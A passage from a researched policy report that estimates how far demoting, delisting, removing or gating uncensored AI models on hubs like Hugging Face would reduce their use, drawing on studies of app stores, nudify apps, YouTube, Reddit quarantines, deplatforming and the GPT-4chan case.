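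Making something look popular can make it more popular. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly started more than 100,000 comments on a website with a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Comments with a fake upvote received more real upvotes. Those with a fake downvote received more real downvotes but also more real upvotes, so their scores ended up no lower than those of comments with no fake vote.

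If a hub downranks a model only by reducing its score, the uploader could buy enough fake likes to make up the difference. Excluding the model from the trending list would be more robust, but the uploader could post it again from a new account. Fake activity could also raise other models' rankings. HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious program in six repositories on another account, anthfu, and one of them was disguised as an uncensored version of a Gemma model. People who look for uncensored models on trending lists therefore face some risk of downloading malware instead.

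### Downloads that do not depend on position

Search rank cannot directly affect downloads made by direct link or by command, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many downloads are made these ways. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the download counts of small models but does not say by how much. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses internal data that count at most one download of each model per user per day. Even so, the counts for models from before 2023 were disproportionately high, largely because outdated software kept loading them. The study's main analysis therefore includes only downloads of models less than a year old. This makes the trends more realistic but does not show what share of the remaining downloads came from search.

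The piracy experiment can still illustrate how much depends on the missing number. Suppose that demotion works as well on a hub as it did on the college-aged participants and has no effect on people who arrive by other routes:

| Share of people who arrive through search or lists (p) | Mild demotion reduces users by | Strong demotion reduces users by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | 39% |
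| 90% | 32% | 70% |

These are probably optimistic figures, given how easily participants could switch to a legal copy of the same film.

Hugging Face could measure how much search results affect downloads by copying Expedia's experiment. It could show a small share of visitors a list in random order, or randomly leave some uncensored models out of the results, and compare how many people download each model. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not control the list.

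## What happens when app stores demote or remove an app?

App stores list apps from many developers, rank them and sometimes remove them, much as hubs do with AI models. Apple publishes its bestseller lists, so researchers can track an app's position daily and see how demand responds when it changes.

Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, used daily data on the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's store to estimate how an app's rank on one day affected demand the next day. People were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. This advantage shrank quickly below the first few places but was still economically significant for apps in the top 50. If model hubs are similar, downranking reduces demand mainly by taking a model off the top of a list, and moving it from 60th place to 600th would change little.

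Comparing an app's rank with the next day's demand helps to establish cause, since later sales cannot raise an earlier rank. But a news story or advertising campaign can lift sales for several days, which would make the effect of rank look larger than it is unless the analysis corrects for it. Ursu's randomly ordered hotel lists avoid this problem and are better evidence that position matters, though hotels are less like models than apps are. Models on hubs are usually free, so the $4.50 has no direct equivalent. App developers seem to believe that rank affects demand, because some pay for downloads to push their apps up the lists.

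### Malicious apps that change stores

The best data on removal concern malicious apps on Android phones, which can install apps from several competing stores. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) used reports from 11.7 million devices that ran NortonLifeLock security software between January 2019 and February 2020. The software recorded each harmful app it detected, from ransomware to intrusive adware, and often which store had installed it. The researchers traced 197,000 harmful apps on 2.46 million devices to the program that had installed them.

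The researchers could not observe removals directly, so they inferred them from installs on the phones in their sample. They measured an app's time in a store from the first day one of the phones installed it to the last. If no phone installed it again before the study ended, they counted it as removed. By this measure, each of the six largest stores removed at least 91 percent of its harmful apps. The true share is probably lower, because the method also counts apps that were still listed but that nobody in the sample installed again.

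About 3,500 of the 197,000 apps, or just under 2 percent, appeared in one store after their last appearance in another. The table compares these migrating apps with all harmful apps in each store.

| Store | Average days in the store, all harmful apps | Average days, apps from another store | Devices infected in the previous store | Devices infected in this store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 78 | 58 | 964 | 3,003 |
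| Huawei | 30 | 64 | 1,039 | 1,543 |
| Xiaomi | 30 | 10 | 4,065 | 471 |
| Samsung | 53 | 24 | 1,599 | 394 |
| Oppo | 28 | 10 | 3,364 | 296 |
| Bazaar | 66 | 64 | 121 | 284 |

The 2 percent is a minimum because the researchers identified apps by file fingerprint, and so would have missed any app that its developer altered before uploading it elsewhere. Their definition also excluded apps that were in two stores at the same time.

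The apps that did move infected 11,152 devices in their previous stores and 5,991 in their new ones, a little over half as many. Apps that moved into Google Play, the largest store, infected three times as many devices as before, while those that moved into Samsung's, Xiaomi's or Oppo's store infected 75 to 91 percent fewer. Migrating apps also disappeared sooner than other harmful apps in every store except Huawei's. Shen and colleagues suggest that the apps were easier for the next store to recognise because the first had already detected them, and they recommend that stores cooperate on removals.

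A model that Hugging Face removed would have to move to a smaller hub. The Android figures suggest that it would lose most of its audience, but they probably overstate how effective removal would be for models. People don't seek out malware, so when a malicious app changes stores, its former victims have no reason to follow it and the developer has to find new ones. But people who want an uncensored model often know its name and will look for it elsewhere.

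The study's data on Fakeapp, a family of malicious apps that imitate popular ones, show how much a large store adds to an app's reach. Google Play held about 7 percent of the family's active files but accounted for about a quarter of the infected devices, so an average file there reached roughly four times as many devices as a file elsewhere. Active Fakeapp files in Google Play fell from 322 in January 2019 to 106 in February 2020, and monthly infections from the store fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. Shen and colleagues credit Google's removals, though the attackers may also have lost interest. The February 2020 data cover only the first 20 days, which exaggerates both declines.

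Removal did not affect copies already on people's phones. Users kept harmful apps for about 20 days on average, even though the security program warned them. Samsung's tool for moving data to a new device can also transfer apps that the store no longer offers. It copied about 14,000 harmful apps to 35,500 new phones, where they stayed for an average of 93 days. A downloaded model can last even longer, because the owner chose to have it and nothing on the computer warns them about it.

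### Nudify apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Many of their users want what the store prohibits, so these users are a closer parallel to people who download uncensored models. Apple and Google had rules against such apps before 2026, but the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, found them in both stores three times that year.

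| 2026 investigation | How the group found the apps | Apps found | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 27 | 31 |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 15 | 7 |
| October | Searches from test accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | 25 | 6 |

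The January figures come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, which found 38 of the apps in both stores. Apple said it had removed 28 apps, one more than the group counted. Each company removed a little over half of the apps on its list.

Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project tested whether people could still find such apps and reported the results in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Its researchers opened new accounts, searched both stores for terms such as "undress", "deepnude" and "face swap", installed the top ten results and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women. About 40 percent of the apps they tested from each store could undress the women or show them in very little clothing. The stores' autocomplete also suggested searches that led to more such apps. Apple placed an ad for a nudify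 app at the top of the results for three of the seven searches, and two of the Google searches showed a row of ads that included some of the most explicit apps in the investigation.

In January, Apple and Google removed individual apps without demoting the whole group, so a person whose usual app had disappeared could probably find a replacement with one search. Many users probably switched to another app in the same store. By October, Google had also restricted related search terms, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That comes closer to delisting the group, but Google does not seem to have published how the restriction affected downloads.

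The table doesn't show that the number of nudify apps grew from January to October, because the October search used broader terms, such as "AI video generator". The October count also included apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie to a picture, as EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out, although the January count included some of these too. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), compared with 705 million for the apps in January. An increase that large in nine months must come mainly from adding very popular general-purpose apps to the list. Most people who downloaded those apps may never have used them to undress anyone.

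The investigations therefore show that equivalent apps remained easy to find, but not how many users switched to them. Measuring that would require download counts from before and after the removals, for both the removed apps and those that stayed.

Some developers changed their apps instead of losing their place in the store. In January, DreamFace and RemakeFace could both produce topless images of a clothed woman. By April neither did, though both still put women in bikinis. The Polish developer of another app, AI Dress Up, released an update with stricter filters within days of hearing from the investigators. Stores can pressure developers in this way because developers can change an app for all its users, especially if the images are made on the developers' servers. A hub could ask an uploader to replace a model with a safer version, but the copies people had already downloaded would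 not change.

Other developers hid the feature. In November, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many of which looked like harmless tools but opened a deepfake generator once installed. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Apple had updated its guidelines to explicitly ban nudify apps disguised as photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, notes that the old rules already prohibited them. Sherman works for an advocacy group that wants legal action against Apple and Google, but the April report supports the point by quoting existing rules that covered these apps.

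An app's name or description often does not reveal what it can do. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nude images. Most were presented as playful photo editors. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, but still approved these. Hubs generally publish models without such a review, so to find dangerous ones they would have to test models after upload or rely on labels that uploaders can leave out.

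False age ratings also weakened the stores' age restrictions. 商傳媒 reports that with parental controls turned on, one test account could still download 24 nudify apps from Apple and another could download 51 from Google, partly because developers had rated the apps as suitable for children. One face-swapping app with a sexually explicit icon was rated suitable for ages four and over.

Many of the removals followed outside pressure. Journalists and the Tech Transparency Project sent the companies lists of apps in January and April. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*, 2026). Apple then took several down (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). The stores also had a financial reason to be slow, since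 they keep up to 30 percent of what users spend inside apps. A hub that offers free models earns no such income from downloads, but if it waits for complaints, it too will mainly restrict the models that people report.

### Closed and open phones

In most of the world, iPhone owners can normally install apps only from Apple's store, although the European Union has required Apple to allow other stores since 2024. If Apple removes an app, iPhone owners can look for a similar one in the store or use a website that does the same thing. Android owners can also install a removed app from another store, or from a file on the web after changing a setting and dismissing a warning.

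Suppose, using invented figures, that Apple and Google each removed every nudify app, and that 1,000 iPhone owners and 1,000 Android owners a month had wanted one. If 200 people in each group used a website instead, displacement on the iPhone would be 0.2 and removal would reduce use by 80 percent. If another 300 Android owners installed an app from outside the store, displacement on Android would be 0.5 and removal would reduce use by only 50 percent. The same measure is therefore less effective when people have an easy alternative.

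How easily a phone lets users install apps from outside its store matters much less if the store still carries equivalents of the removed app, because hardly any users then need to look elsewhere. This seems to have happened with nudify apps in 2026. Apple controlled its phones much more tightly than Google did, but 39 percent of the top results in its store could still digitally undress women, compared with 41 percent in Google's.

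A model hub is more like Android than the iPhone, and its users have even more freedom. A model is a set of files that an ordinary computer can run without a store's approval. To get a copy from another source, a user may only have to change the address in a command, with no setting to change or warning to dismiss. Lin and colleagues found that smaller hubs already hold many of the same uncensored models. Even a program such as Ollama has much less control than Apple, because users can run the same files in a different program.

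Removal still makes people find a copy elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. Fakeapp programs from Google Play stayed on phones for 29 days on average, compared with 15 days for the Fakeapp family as a whole, and Shen and colleagues think people trusted them more because they came from Google Play. Some users may likewise hesitate to download a model of several gigabytes from an unfamiliar site. Removal from a large hub should therefore deter casual users more than it deters people who know which model they want.

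Phone apps that depend on an AI model are a partial exception, because they need the store's approval even if the model does not. In April the Tech Transparency Project found an iPhone app called Uncensored AI that used xAI's Grok to make a topless picture of a clothed woman. After the group contacted the developer, he tightened the app's moderation settings, renamed it and raised its age rating to 18.

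## What happened when platforms recommended extremist content less?

YouTube and Reddit have made some material harder to find without taking it down, much as a hub does when it downranks or delists a model. Unlike malicious apps, this material has an audience that wants it. Researchers have also followed communities that platforms banned outright, so the evidence covers both mild and severe measures.

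### YouTube's 2019 change

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules, less often. The change also covered videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube said that the two groups made up less than 1 percent of its content. The videos stayed online and could still appear in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The change was milder than delisting, which would also have hidden the videos from search.

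In June 2019, Google's *our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70 percent fall in watch time from recommendations. The second figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January, and covers only recommendations in the United States of channels that the viewer does not subscribe to.

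In the formula R = p × e × (1 − d), the 70 percent is roughly e, the share of viewing that the change blocked on one route. YouTube did not publish p, the share of all borderline viewing that came through that route. Total viewing fell by at most 35 percent if p was 50 percent, and by at most 14 percent if p was 20 percent. The drop would be smaller if some viewers found the videos another way. Outsiders cannot check the 70 percent figure directly, because YouTube does not disclose which videos it classes as borderline.

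### What YouTube recommended afterwards

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested the claim by collecting recommendations themselves. Every day between October 2018 and February 2020, they took the newest video from each of about 1,080 news and information channels and recorded the 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations. A program then used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate whether the video promoted a conspiracy theory. In a test, 78 percent of the videos the program flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86 percent of all the conspiratorial videos.

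Conspiracy videos fell from almost 10 percent of YouTube's recommendations at their peak in late 2018 to about 3 percent at their lowest point in early June 2019. That is close to the drop YouTube reported, but the share then rose again. When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, which more people see, conspiracy videos were only 40 percent less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the change. The announcement also came just after an unusual peak, so the share might have fallen somewhat even if YouTube had changed nothing.

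Some of the rebound came from channels that YouTube had not demoted. Ten channels supplied more than 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5 percent afterwards. The share from five other channels, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with ordinary ones. Similarly, if a model hub demotes a few notorious accounts, dangerous models from accounts that upload mostly ordinary ones could take their place.

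Faddoul and colleagues collected the recommendations without logging in, so they saw what YouTube suggests to a viewer with no history. People who often watch conspiracy videos were probably recommended more of them, and the study cannot show whether their recommendations changed as much.

Fewer recommendations could also mean that fewer people find and share a video. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the four months before and after the announcement. They compared videos from mainstream news channels with three groups of videos that YouTube had probably demoted.

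| Videos | Links on Twitter after the announcement | Links on Reddit after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos found by Faddoul and colleagues | Fell by about 0.8% a day | Fell by about 0.6% a day |
| Videos from politically extreme channels | Fell by about 0.4% a day | Fell by about 0.3% a day |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | No significant change | Rose by about 16% |
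| Mainstream news videos | Rose by about 0.2% a day | Rose by about 10%, then by 0.1% a day |

The first row may exaggerate the effect. Faddoul and colleagues selected these videos because YouTube recommended them heavily, and such recommendations peaked in late 2018. Many of the videos were therefore probably most popular before the change, and people would have shared them less as they aged even without it. The result for extreme channels is more convincing because Buntain and colleagues included those channels' videos whether or not YouTube had recommended them.

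The rise in Reddit links to conspiracy channels has at least two possible explanations, according to Buntain and colleagues. The channels may have deleted their most extreme videos and made milder ones that complied with the new policy, or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with others from the same channels. The study measured only sharing, so people may have watched the demoted videos as much as before.

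### How viewers reached extremist channels

YouTube's change could affect only people who relied on its recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined how many did, using browsing data from 1,181 Americans who agreed to be tracked between July and December 2020. A browser extension logged the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those run by white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views seem legitimate.

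About 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist videos. Viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women or Black people in a survey two years earlier, which suggests they held such views before they watched these videos in 2020.

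People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of the views of extremist videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative videos was 93 percent. Many non-subscribers also watched such videos, but only for a few seconds a week on average. About half of the views of both kinds came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a social media site or a search engine. That is only somewhat more than the 42 percent for mainstream news videos, so outside links matter for all three kinds of video.

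Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads people to more extreme material than they were looking for. They counted a case when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and did not subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 percent of participants and accounted for 0.01 percent of all video visits.

These results may mean that recommendations never brought extremist channels many viewers, so YouTube's change can't have made much difference. Alternatively, the change may have worked, but the study began too late to capture viewing habits before it. Some subscribers may have found their channels through recommendations before 2019. Chen and colleagues have no data from that period, but they cite a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that covers 2016 to 2019. It found a similarly small and concentrated audience, with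 36 to 41 percent of views coming from outside YouTube. This supports the first explanation, though that study did not record which recommendations people saw.

Newer research has not settled this disagreement. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites audits that found that recommendations could lead viewers to extremist videos, and later studies that found that viewers arrived mainly through their own preferences, subscriptions and outside links.

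If uncensored models resemble extremist channels, p is modest, because many users arrive through chat groups or links that the hub does not control. But YouTube left the demoted videos in its search results, and a hub can change its search ranking too. People looking for an uncensored model may also depend more on search than people who already follow a broadcaster.

### Reddit's quarantine

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each devoted to one topic. In September 2018 the company introduced a "quarantine" for subreddits that it considered highly offensive but did not want to ban. A quarantined subreddit disappears from search results, recommendations and the page of popular posts from across the site. Anyone with the address can still visit it after clicking through a warning. The equivalent for a model would be to delist it and show a pop-up like Hugging Face's "Not For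 All Audiences" message.

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two of the largest quarantined communities. r/TheRedPill was an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump with more than 750,000 subscribers, and its members often posted racist content. The researchers compared the six months before each quarantine with the six months after it. For each community, they also measured changes in 100 other subreddits to rule out trends affecting all of Reddit.

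| Measure | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| People posting for the first time | Down 80% | Down 58% |
| Total posts | Down 52% | Up 4%, not unusual compared with other subreddits |
| Use of misogynistic or racist terms | No significant change | No significant change |

The quarantine greatly reduced the number of newcomers in both communities, despite the publicity it received. Its effect on existing members is less clear. Post counts include newcomers' posts, so posting in r/TheRedPill may have fallen partly because fewer people joined. In r/The_Donald, the number of posts hardly changed even with far fewer newcomers, which suggests that existing members posted at least as much as before. Those who stayed also used as many slurs as before, although Reddit had hoped that a quarantine would encourage communities to reform.

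The missing newcomers do not seem to have joined similar communities on Reddit. The number of newcomers rose significantly in only two of the 100 subreddits that the researchers compared with r/The_Donald, and in none of those compared with r/TheRedPill. The study did not track whether people went to other websites instead. It also counted only people who posted, so it cannot show how many kept reading without posting.

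This is the closest test of delisting, but Reddit hid the communities and added the warning on the same day, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. A hub that only hid a model might get a weaker result. Both cases also involve very large political or social communities. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a second study of the r/The_Donald quarantine, calls such measures "almost completely unexplored", since most research is about bans.

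### Communities that moved to their own sites

When a platform bans a community, its members must either give up or move. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald prepared a backup site after Reddit quarantined the forum, and most of the activity moved there when Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017, and former members quickly organised a replacement.

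The researchers collected everything posted in the 120 days before and after each move:

| Community | People posting on Reddit | People posting on the new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The number of people posting fell by 52 percent in The_Donald and 87 percent in Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also report that daily posts dropped by 55 and 73 percent. Those figures differ from the table because they estimate the sudden drop at the time of the move, compared with the earlier trend. Posting on The_Donald's new site later recovered, possibly because of the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The Incels forum had been growing quickly before the ban, so its new site fell short of that trend even though its total was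 higher than before. Over four months, the bans shrank both communities a great deal but did little to reduce how much they posted.

Posts per person roughly doubled in The_Donald and rose about ninefold in Incels, seemingly mostly because casual members dropped out. To test whether the bans had instead made members angrier and more active, the researchers looked for people who used the same username on Reddit and the new site. These people had already been far more active than average on Reddit. In The_Donald, they averaged 127 posts each, compared with 37 for all users. After moving, they typically posted about 40 percent less in The_Donald and 30 percent less in Incels.

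Matching by username covered only about 20 percent of users on The_Donald's new site and 13 percent on Incels' new site, and people who changed their names may have behaved differently. Other research on individual activity is mixed. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that members of two banned subreddits generally posted less after moving to the site Voat. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an earlier study in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active on the fringe site Gab and wrote more toxic posts there.

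The language in The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that a program rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 42 percent, and then declined slowly. Incels showed no significant change. A ban can therefore leave a smaller group that is more extreme on average, partly because the moderate members have left.

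### People who stayed behind

Studies of migration follow the people who moved, but most of a banned group's audience may stay where it is. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) examined six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They sampled 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts and tracked their later activity on Facebook. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, so they had data outsiders cannot get but also an interest in the result.

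On average, these people saw about 10 percent fewer hateful posts per day, a drop of almost half a post from the usual 4.9. They also saw less hateful content from people whom Facebook had not removed. This suggests that the organisations had been pushing hateful material to many people who would not have sought it out.

In contrast, people who had viewed the most posts by the removed members initially viewed and posted more hateful content. Within two months, they were doing less of both than before the removals. Thomas and Wahedi interpret the early increase as a sign that this group had not immediately found the organisation elsewhere, but they could not check because they had data only from Facebook.

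Other accounts can also benefit from a ban. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that after Twitter removed accounts, tweets by related right-wing commentators spread 88 percent more. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured attention across the internet instead of on one site, and found that banned influencers received less of it. The two findings are compatible, since a banned person can lose attention while people with similar views gain it.

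### Parler

When Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline, its users moved elsewhere almost completely. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites but spent little or no time on Parler. The data came from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it record their internet use.

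| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

In the formula, displacement was close to 1, and Parler's shutdown did not measurably reduce fringe site use. The Reddit bans seem to have worked much better, but part of the difference comes from how researchers measured results. The study of The_Donald and Incels counted only people who posted on one successor site, while the Parler study counted visits to ten other platforms, including by people who only read. If former members of r/The_Donald went to Telegram, or read the new site without posting, the Reddit study would not have counted them as having moved.

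Parler's users had already chosen a fringe network and had several similar ones to move to, whereas members of a banned subreddit could stay on Reddit and read other communities. Parler's shutdown also came during exceptional political unrest and lasted only about six weeks, so the result may not hold for a quieter period.

Someone who was only browsing Hugging Face can download an ordinary model instead of an uncensored one, like a subreddit member who stays on Reddit. Someone who specifically wants a model that never refuses is more like a Parler user, and can already get many of the same files from other hubs.

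Removing an item can also prompt people to upload it again on the same site. In May 2020 YouTube took down "Plandemic", a film that made false claims about vaccines and the coronavirus. Buntain and colleagues found that Twitter links to the original soon dropped to zero, but people shared re-uploaded copies for the rest of the month and linked to BitChute, a video site with looser rules. They suggest that demoting the film might have provoked less defiance, which is plausible but untested. People who upload models could respond to a removal in the same way, and they already have many repackaged copies to upload.

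### Repeated viewing and a single download

Channels and forums lose members all the time, so they shrink if they stop attracting new ones. A person who has downloaded a model, however, can keep using it without returning to the hub. The same restriction can therefore shrink a forum but only slow the spread of a model.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members. Every month 100 people join and 10 percent of the members leave, so its size stays the same. A quarantine then cuts newcomers by 58 percent, as happened in r/The_Donald, so 42 people join each month. After a year the forum has about 580 members, and it eventually settles at 420.

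Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded a model and 100 more do so every month. If delisting also cuts new downloads by 58 percent, 1,504 people will have the model a year later, compared with 2,200 without delisting. Delisting will have prevented 696 people from getting the model, but the number who have it will still have grown by about half. These figures are invented, and they leave out people who find another copy or delete the one they have.

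Timing therefore matters more for models. In Faddoul and colleagues' data, YouTube's recommendations took more than four months after the announcement to reach their lowest point. After a delay like that, a platform can still prevent a channel's future viewing, but the usual six weeks of interest in an open model would already be over.

Moving to another source is also easier for a model's users than for a forum's. Members of a banned forum have to keep visiting the new site and may find fewer people to talk to there. A model's user has to find a copy only once, and the model works equally well however few people use it. Displacement could therefore be higher for models than for forums, even if their users are no more determined.

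Reddit's quarantine affected existing members least, while the number of newcomers fell by 58 to 80 percent. That makes the Reddit evidence more encouraging for hubs, because people who already have a model no longer need the hub, and those it can still influence are mostly newcomers. But many of Reddit's newcomers probably came across the forums by chance, whereas someone who searches for an uncensored model already knows what they want. Downloading a file is also less public than posting in a notorious forum, so a warning may put off fewer people on a hub.

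Models also go out of date. Someone who downloaded an uncensored model in 2024 may want a newer, more capable one in 2026 and will have to look for it. A hub that promptly restricts each new version gets another chance to deter that person, although it cannot take away the old copy.

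## Do access gates reduce downloads?

An access gate applies however someone tries to download a model from a hub, including through a direct link or a command. It may deter people who don't want to log in or share their name, and it can let the uploader refuse people who seem unsuitable. It also leaves a record of who obtained the files, which might discourage misuse or help someone trace it later. Most gates do only some of this. For example, a gate that admits everyone who clicks a button keeps a record and may deter some casual users, but it doesn't refuse anyone.

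### How a gate works on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, the uploader normally decides whether a model has a gate and whether approval is automatic or manual. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, people can request access only in a browser, even if they use a script to download the files with their access token. Anyone the uploader rejects cannot ask again.

Uploaders can add their own questions, for example about the applicant's country, company or intended use, and a checkbox promising non-commercial use. With automatic approval, nobody has to read the answers. Uploaders can also block visitors from the European Union. Hugging Face identifies these visitors by IP address, so a VPN would probably get around the block.

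According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a paying organisation can put many models behind one gate, so that a single approval gives a user access to all of them, including any added later. But the organisation must own every model in the group, so it cannot extend the gate to copies on other people's accounts.

A scan posted on Hugging Face in May 2025 found gates on only 17,126 of the 1,723,818 models on the site, or about 1 percent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* estimates that gated models received about 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025, based on a sample of the most downloaded models. Gated models can therefore still become popular. But these percentages are little help in estimating how many people gates turn away, because companies such as Meta gate models that would be in great demand anyway.

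### Copies without the gate

Anyone who has passed a gate can upload the files again from their own account, unchanged or in an altered or compressed version, and the new page has no gate unless that person adds one. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, point out that this makes gates easy to circumvent. They want hubs to apply the original model's gate to copies and derived models, and to find these with automated checks of how similar two models are. Their paper is about models that imitate a particular person's writing, but the proposal would apply to any model.

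A check of this kind could compare the models' weights. Unlike a file fingerprint, it could still work after light retraining or compression, because these changes often leave the weights close to their original values. Iofinova and colleagues do not test a method and call their suggestions "somewhat speculative". A hub would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as a match, which is hard for merges that blend a gated model with several others. The hub could check only the models on its own site.

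Inherited gates would help less with uncensored models than with plain copies. Many uncensored models derive from Qwen, which forum users recommend to people who cannot get past Meta's gates, and versions of an ungated model have no gate to inherit. When the original is gated, the hub must decide who reviews applicants for the uncensored versions. If everyone whom Meta had approved for a Llama model could download them, those people would have been approved only for a model with safeguards, which is a much lower standard than approval for a model without them.

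Some licences also allow ungated copies. In kno10's thread *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, a user argued that gating a model with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence was pointless because anyone could upload the files to an ungated page. The user said they had considered doing so. Hugging Face could still refuse to host the copy, even though the developer's licence permits it.

### GPT-4chan and a gate that came too late

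Hugging Face built its gating feature in a hurry, for a model that was already public. Yannic Kilcher announced GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a hate-filled message board, in a video on June 3, 2022. By then his bots had posted more than 30,000 messages on the board with it. According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before releasing the model, but the gate was not ready. One employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

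Much of the dispute took place in *Decision to Post*, a thread that the user KCramer opened on the model's page. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, asked for the kind of access control that medical researchers use for sensitive data. Applicants describe their project and sign an agreement, and for the MIMIC dataset they must also pass a course in research ethics. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company was working on a gate. Other users wanted Hugging Face to disable downloads until the gate was ready, and one warned that the model already had over a thousand downloads.

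Hugging Face then rushed out the gating feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan, so its staff can evidently gate a model without leaving the decision to the uploader. One user, who said they wanted the model for research, complained that it would not load even after they had clicked the gate's button. Another replied with links to copies on GitHub and the Internet Archive, and later said they had mirrored the model because they thought it should be allowed.

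Soon afterwards, Hugging Face disabled access completely. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the company had tried to design a gate that would admit people only for research. A click-through gate could not have enforced that restriction.

GPT-4chan had a little over 1,400 downloads when Hugging Face removed it, according to The Gradient, so roughly 70 percent of the downloads happened before the gate existed, and even a perfect gate could not have prevented them. The case can't show whether the gate deterred anyone, because the gate was in place only briefly and interest may already have been fading. The block also didn't keep similar models off the site permanently. The repackager mradermacher later uploaded *GPT4chan-8B-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies of another model, with labels linking it to a collection of 4chan posts.

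### LLaMA and a gate that leaked

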